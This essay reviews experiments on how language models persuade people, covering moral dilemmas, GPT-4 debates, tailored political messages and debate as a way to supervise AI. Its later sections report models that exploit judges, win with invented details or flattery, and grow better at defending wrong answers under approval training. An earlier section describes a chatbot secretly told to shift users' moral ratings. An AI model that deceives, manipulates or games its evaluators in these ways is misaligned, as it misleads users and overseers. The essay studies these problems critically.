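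The researchers measured moral inclinations with process dissociation. Someone who refuses to harm one person to save several may care a lot about the rule against harm or may care little about outcomes, and a single answer can't show which. The method therefore uses two kinds of dilemma, with ten of each. In the first kind, the harm produces a better outcome overall, so following the rule and seeking the best outcome lead to different choices. In the second, a similar harm achieves too little to justify it, so both lead to refusal.

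Let *c* be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories agree, and *i* the share she rejects when they conflict. In the method's standard form, her utilitarian score *U* and deontological score *D* are:

*U* = *c* − *i*

*D* = *i* / (1 − *U*)

Suppose she rejects nine of the ten acts that do little good but only five of the ten that do a lot. Her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which measures how much the outcome affects her answers. Her deontological score is 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83, which estimates how often she rejects harm when outcomes don't decide her answer. Someone who always goes by the outcome has a utilitarian score of 1, which makes the second formula divide by zero, so the researchers had to exclude a few such people.

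The table gives each model's effect on the inclination it was promoting. The scores are standardised, so a change of 1 is about one standard deviation.

| Model | Inclination | One week before the conversations | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Outcome-based | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The immediate shifts were almost identical, at 0.83 and 0.84. About 70% of the first and 80% of the second remained after two weeks.

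A second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, people who talked to the rule-based model scored 0.63 higher on deontological inclination, and people who talked to the outcome-based model scored 0.61 higher on utilitarian inclination.

This symmetry is evidence that the models' persuasiveness did not depend on which view was right. Whether rules or outcomes should take priority in these dilemmas, one model led people away from the right view about as effectively as the other led them toward it.

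But it doesn't prove that people were insensitive to the quality of the arguments. As with the minimum wage, there may be good reasons on both sides, and someone who has thought little about consequences may be right to give them more weight after hearing a good case for doing so.

If a model is more persuasive when it argues for one moral conclusion than for the opposite one, that doesn't prove that people respond to the quality of the arguments. The more persuasive conclusion may be closer to what people already think, or may suit their interests better.

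Researchers could learn more by having everyone talk to both models, in random order. People who weigh the reasons should end up with similar views whichever model they talk to first, while people who defer would end up closer to the position of the model they talked to last.

Lyu and colleagues argue that the shifts lasted because people had internalised the arguments. However, the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas people had already discussed, so people may just have remembered their answers. No group received the models' verdicts without the arguments, so the study also can't rule out that people simply deferred to the models.

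*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, gives another reason to be cautious in interpreting lasting attitude change. GPT-3.5 used utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative arguments in conversations about kidney markets and free trade. All four shifted attitudes at first, but only the narrative arguments still had an effect after seven weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference.

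In their second study, Lyu and colleagues also asked participants about eleven policy proposals that the models had not discussed, such as allowing the torture of terrorists, guaranteeing freedom of choice on abortion and making vaccination compulsory. The increase in deontological inclination was associated with less willingness to vote for all eleven, by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a 7-point scale. The outcome-based model had no comparable effect.

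This suggests that the rule-based model changed more than people's answers to 20 dilemmas. But the analysis assumes that people's moral inclinations caused their views on policy, and the experiment did not vary those inclinations directly. All eleven proposals were also for something new, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that the rule-based model made people reluctant to endorse changes that might do wrong. Such a general reluctance would not be understanding in Hills's sense, which requires applying the right reason to each case.

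### Stricter and more lenient judgments

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to make the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly, on a 1-to-9 scale of immorality. They discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about a neutral topic such as cats and dogs.

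The chatbot encouraged leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and strictness if it was below 5. Ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it encouraged leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it encouraged strictness. Two weeks later, these ratings were 6.8 and 4.7, respectively. Average ratings of acts that people had not discussed hardly changed.

This is a weaker test of symmetrical success than it seems, because the researchers did not assign the direction at random. Very high and very low ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate again, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking at undiscussed acts that had also started above or below 5. The immediate effects remained after this check, though the one for leniency only barely did. By the follow-up, ratings of the undiscussed acts that had started above 5 had fallen too.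 The researchers' check on the follow-up covers only the change since the conversation, so it doesn't establish how much of the total two-week shift the chatbot caused.

The samples were also small, with only 26 people contributing to the analysis of stricter judgments and 47 of the 53 completing the follow-up. "Moral values" is a broad term for ratings of eight acts, especially since people's views on how much punishment the acts deserved changed only weakly and inconsistently.

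The study is still useful because the chatbot was instructed to ask questions and raise considerations without telling people to change their ratings or revealing which way it was steering them. If it complied, people had no explicit verdict to defer to, although they may have guessed which side it favoured. The immediate shifts are therefore some evidence that considerations can change moral judgments without a recommendation.

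These results are not evidence that people made better judgments. The chatbot had instructions to emphasise irreversible harm and the duties of a person's role when arguing for a stricter rating, and pressure and good motives when arguing for a more lenient one. Each of these can be a good reason, but the chatbot chose them to suit the rating it was arguing for, regardless of which mattered most in the case.

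## Debates, and what winning one shows

In most of the experiments described so far, one persuader made a case and the listener could only question it or object. A debate may be a fairer test of the arguments because both sides have an advocate, though the result also depends on the debaters' skill, how much time they have and who picks the winner.

### GPT-4 against human opponents

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers sorted the topics into three groups by how strong people's opinions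 on them tended to be, which made 12 conditions with 50 debates each.

The researchers assigned sides at random, regardless of what participants believed. Each debate had a four-minute opening, a three-minute rebuttal and a three-minute conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how the odds of participants moving toward their opponent's position changed, compared with debating a human who had no personal information about them.

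| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal information | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only the last result is clearly different from zero. It means that if we compare one debate against GPT-4 with personal information and one against a human without it, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, ignoring ties.

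In the other three conditions, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue. People who spend ten minutes making a case may persuade themselves of it. Part of GPT-4's success with personal information was therefore that its opponents did not shift toward their assigned side as people did in the other debates.

GPT-4's arguments contained more analytical language and were harder to read. The human debaters wrote more, used "I" and "you" more often, told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent. Some of these differences came from GPT-4's instructions, which limited it to one or two sentences per stage and barred it from addressing its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. Models with no length limit may succeed by making more claims than their opponents can answer, but GPT-4 wrote too little to have won that way.

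Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three times out of four. Adjusting for what they believed about their opponent barely changed the results, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 produced better arguments. But they measured only style and persuasion. Words like "because" and "therefore" don't show that a text's reasons support its conclusion, and they didn't check whether GPT-4's reasons supported its conclusions.

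Human debaters might also have done badly because many were defending views they didn't hold. When the researchers counted only opponents whose assigned side matched their own opinion, GPT-4 with access to personal information was still more persuasive, although the estimate was very imprecise (6% to 367% higher odds).

### Better arguments or better-fitted ones

GPT-4 did better with personal information than without it, but the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Its writing style was about the same either way. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues with different people. In a debate on school uniforms, for instance, it might have mentioned the cost of clothes to someone without a job and discipline to a conservative.

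An argument chosen this way can be better for a particular listener. On the Bayesian account, an argument's strength depends on what the listener already believes, so it helps to raise a relevant point she has overlooked. But whether uniforms are a good policy doesn't depend on who hears the argument. If a model tells one person only about costs and another only about discipline, each hears the part of the case most likely to persuade them, and neither can judge the policy as a whole.

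One way to tell whether a tailored message persuades through better argument or better fit is to show it to people it wasn't written for. If only the fit is better, the message should lose its advantage with them. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* describes a similar experiment, in which people with different politics rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their own ideology. A participant one standard deviation more liberal than another would give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician who used liberal messages instead of conservative ones. Because this advantage depended on the reader, it came from the fit.

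Larger experiments have found that tailoring makes little difference to how far people change their views. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages tailored to users based on their data. These messages moved people by 4.8 points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

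The 2025 experiments on British politics tested tailoring much more thoroughly. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. They also trained models, and the reward model that chose between replies, on data including nine demographic and political details about each person. Across these methods, personal information added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a fifth of the gain from instructing models to present facts and evidence. No method added more than 1 point.

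*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored messages and conversations with a single generic message. GPT-4 argued against the views of 3,681 Americans on either immigration or the teaching of controversial topics in schools. One group read a generic message, and another read a message tailored to their background and opinions. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case. A fourth had a "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the model asked questions to draw out people's own reasons for changing their minds.

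Most of these approaches moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, and none was detectably better than the generic message. The researchers also had GPT-4o summarise each text's main argument in one sentence. The summaries were very similar across the four approaches, so the experiment varied the presentation but kept the argument roughly the same.

Argyle and colleagues think their results support the view that the quality of an argument's content matters more than tailoring or engagement. That may be true, but they did not vary quality, and the results would look the same if people responded equally to any competent message. A one-sentence summary also can't show whether an argument was made carefully or carelessly.

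The motivational interviews are more informative, because the model offered no facts or arguments of its own. These interviews were often the least persuasive approach, and on immigration they had no clear effect. As in the conspiracy theory experiments that removed the counter-evidence, the model did worse when it couldn't give people reasons.

These results conflict less than they seem to with the 2025 experiments, in which conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message. If a generic message moves people by 3 points, a gain of that size would be 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Argyle and colleagues could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5 points.

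The large effect of personal information in the debates with GPT-4 may be partly luck, since there were only 150 debates with each version of the model. The short messages may also have increased the effect. Personal information helps a lot in choosing which point to make when a model can write only a sentence or two, but a model that makes 25 claims will probably mention whatever matters to the listener anyway.

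### Arguing back

Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, found similar differences between model and human writing in arguments from an experiment with 1,251 participants. The models used more complex grammar and vocabulary than people did, and more moral language, but no more emotional language. Complex writing might impress readers who can't follow it, or it might be needed to state a qualification accurately. Models and people were about equally persuasive in this experiment, so complexity didn't give the models an overall lead.

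Persuasion can also depend on whether people know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that always argued against their view. Some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI disagreed less, used "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own view and changed their minds more.

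Participants in pilot studies said they saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind because it has no real opinions or its position is fixed. When Tomaino told people that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message but couldn't reply to it.

The same model wrote the replies under both labels, so better arguments don't explain the AI's advantage. It is less clear whether arguing back helps people reach the truth. A listener who objects may find a flaw in a bad argument, but she may also talk herself out of accepting a good one. To find out which happens more often, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with questions that have right answers.

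According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, labelling a message as AI-written could make people more receptive to opposing views. Tormala, one of the researchers, notes that the research did not consider whether the messages were accurate, so the label could also help misinformation spread.

Other experiments have found that the AI label had no effect or the opposite effect. In an experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, people changed their views more when they thought the model was human. In the debates with GPT-4, participants who believed they had faced an AI moved further toward its side, but some may have decided their opponent was an AI because it argued well.

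### Who decides the winner

De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, asked whether models that debate persuasively also understand debates. They collected 38 debates between a person and an OpenAI model and 13 between two models. People chose their own topics, from whether cats are better than dogs to whether Britain should legalise cannabis. In 28 of the debates, the model followed rules, designed for education, about when to question, challenge or concede. After these debates, 11% of the participants said they had changed their position.

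The researchers then converted the debates to audio and played them to 15 people. The five who didn't know that AI was involved reported changing their minds 62% of the time, compared with about 35% for the ten who did know. Listeners who knew or suspected were also more critical of the model's arguments. This is the reverse of what Tomaino found, but one group had only five people, so a few unusual listeners could have produced the difference.

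Five professional annotators and four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, also assessed the transcripts. They judged whether each argument had reasons and whether those reasons supported the conclusion, scored its strength and named a winner. After correcting for chance, de Wynter and Yuan found mostly poor agreement between the models' assessments and the annotators'. The annotators chose the side with the higher total score as the winner in 73% of cases. The models did so in 55% on average, and DeepSeek R1 in only 35%.

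De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can argue convincingly without understanding the debate, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The models that judged the debates were deliberately different from the ones that took part, so the poor judging doesn't show that the debaters failed to understand their own arguments. Naming a winner with a lower total score isn't necessarily a mistake either, because one decisive argument can outweigh several fairly good ones, though that can hardly explain a figure as low as 35%.

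The judges were also older models, and other research is more favourable to AI judges. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators? (2024)* found moderately high agreement between experts and Google's PaLM 2, an even older model. In *STATe-of-Thoughts (2026)*, a model judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed with the majority of human judges 72% of the time. Pairs of human judges agreed with each other only 56% of the time.

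Expertise doesn't seem to remove this disagreement. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models (2026)*, two law graduates read pairs of arguments for the same side of a legal dispute and said which was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by guessing. If judges differ this much, the result of a debate can depend heavily on who judges it.

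### Unequal opponents

Chess players' Elo ratings show how a difference in skill affects what a victory means. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, ignoring draws. Suppose the better case in a debate is worth 100 points. The table compares a debate between equals with one in which debater A is 400 points stronger than debater B.

| | Equal debaters | A is 400 points stronger |
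|---|---|---|
| A wins with the better case | 64% | 95% |
| A wins with the worse case | 36% | 85% |
| Chance that A had the better case if A wins | 64% | 53% |
| Chance that B had the better case if B wins | 64% | 74% |

These figures assume that each debater is equally likely to get the better case. When the stronger debater wins, we learn almost nothing about the case, because that debater would probably have won with either side. We learn more when the weaker debater wins, since it needed a good case to do so.

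Speed and length can create the same imbalance as skill. The people who debated GPT-4 had three minutes to think of a rebuttal and type it. If someone couldn't answer a point in that time, there may have been no good answer, or they may not have found it. With coaching, the expert debaters matched an AI limited to their speed and message length.

Someone who discusses a topic alone with a model is both its opponent and the judge. If she can't think of a reply, that can feel like evidence that the model is right, but it is weak evidence if she knows little about the subject and stronger evidence if she is an expert.

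### Comparable models on both sides

If the same model argues both sides, both debaters have the same general skill. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debates of this kind as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal relies on lying convincingly being harder than exposing a lie.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate using questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. The judges couldn't read the story, but a tool showed them whether the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after talking to a single adviser that was equally likely to defend either answer. Without a debate or an adviser, they were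 right 60% of the time.

Later experiments used factual claims about the real world. Rahman and colleagues had models debate claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Debates | Human accuracy after a debate | Human accuracy after a single adviser | Likelihood ratio for winning a debate |
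|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, stories with verified quotations | 88% | 78% | 7.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 70% | 60% | 2.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, scientific and technological developments | 58% | 49% | 1.4 |

The likelihood ratios (88% to 12% for the story questions, for example) reflect both the debate's effect and what the judges already knew. Judges of the story questions were right 60% of the time without any help, which would give a ratio of 1.5.

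In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the judges' accuracy rose significantly, from 41% to 58%. But going by the percentages, there were probably only about 90 judges, so the 58% has a margin of error of about 10 points and could be no better than guessing. The 9-point lead over the single adviser could also be due to chance. When the researchers added judges who read debates before discussing them in groups, accuracy after the debate was 61%.

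After these debates, more confident judges were more likely to be right. Among those who were at least 75% confident, 74% were right. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern, with 94% accuracy among judgments made with at least 75% confidence. In Jones and colleagues' experiments with a single adviser, by contrast, unsure people became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

The verified quotations may explain much of the success with the story questions. Khan and colleagues point out that without such quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and the judge would have no way to find out. When judges chose wrongly, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. The researchers also selected the judges, training 30 people and keeping the 21 who gave the best answers and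 explanations in a test.

Discussing the debates didn't make the judges more accurate. In the groups that Carro and colleagues studied, 63% of judges were right after reading the debate and 62% after talking it over. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

### What training to win selects for

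As with the reward model in the 2025 experiments, rewarding a model for winning debates encourages it to give good reasons only if good reasons win. If invented details, flattery or a confident tone win instead, the model learns to use those, even without any intention to deceive.

Suppose a model drafts 16 replies and sends the one that listeners are most likely to accept. Choosing this way makes the model more persuasive whether it is defending a true answer or a false one. If the answer is true, the chosen reply may be the one with the clearest proof, but a false answer has no sound proof, so a reply defending it must persuade listeners some other way.

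Khan and colleagues tested this kind of selection using AI judges. As they made a single adviser more persuasive, it improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judges became less accurate. They suggest that the adviser's earlier training had already made it good at defending right answers, so it had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

In debates, the same kind of selection made the judges more accurate. As the debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew. An opponent can expose an invented detail, so a draft that would convince someone who heard only one side may lose a debate. However, the researchers only chose between drafts and did not train the models. Longer training against the same judge might uncover mistakes that the judge makes repeatedly.

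Ordinary training on human approval can have the same problem as training a single adviser. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that such training made people more likely to accept a model's answers as correct without making the answers correct more often. Human approval therefore became a less reliable sign of a right answer.

Researchers have more recently trained models through debate, with mixed results. Wells and colleagues (2026), as reported by Carro and colleagues, found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that models trained through debate gamed their reward less than models trained with ordinary feedback from an AI. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a varied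 jury might reduce this risk.

### When a win would be informative

A win is stronger evidence of a better case if the debaters are equally skilled, have the same time, space and access to evidence, and can answer each other's claims. The judge should be able to check the important facts, as the readers of the verified quotations could, and the debaters should not have been trained to please that judge. These conditions don't guarantee that the better case wins, because both debaters may miss the decisive argument.

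The choice of which debates to publish also matters. If a company runs 20 debates and publishes only the five that its preferred side won, those wins are weak evidence that the side's case is sound. To avoid this, the company would have to decide in advance which debates to report.

Perfectly matched debaters are hard to find, but any two debaters can swap sides and debate again. If the same debater wins both times, the result probably reflects skill, whereas the same side winning both times is evidence for that side's case. In the Elo example, a side that wins both debates has a 76% chance of being the better one, whether the debaters are equal or 400 points apart. However, the same side wins both debates only 19% of the time when the debaters are 400 points apart, compared with 54% when they are equal.

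This calculation assumes that the judges have no preference between the sides. A judge who already favours a higher minimum wage may choose that side in both debates, whatever the arguments. Carro and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing their judges, so that about half began with the right general belief about the topic and half with the wrong one. No one can say which beliefs are right on questions of value, but researchers could still recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents and see whether one side persuades more of those who began against it.
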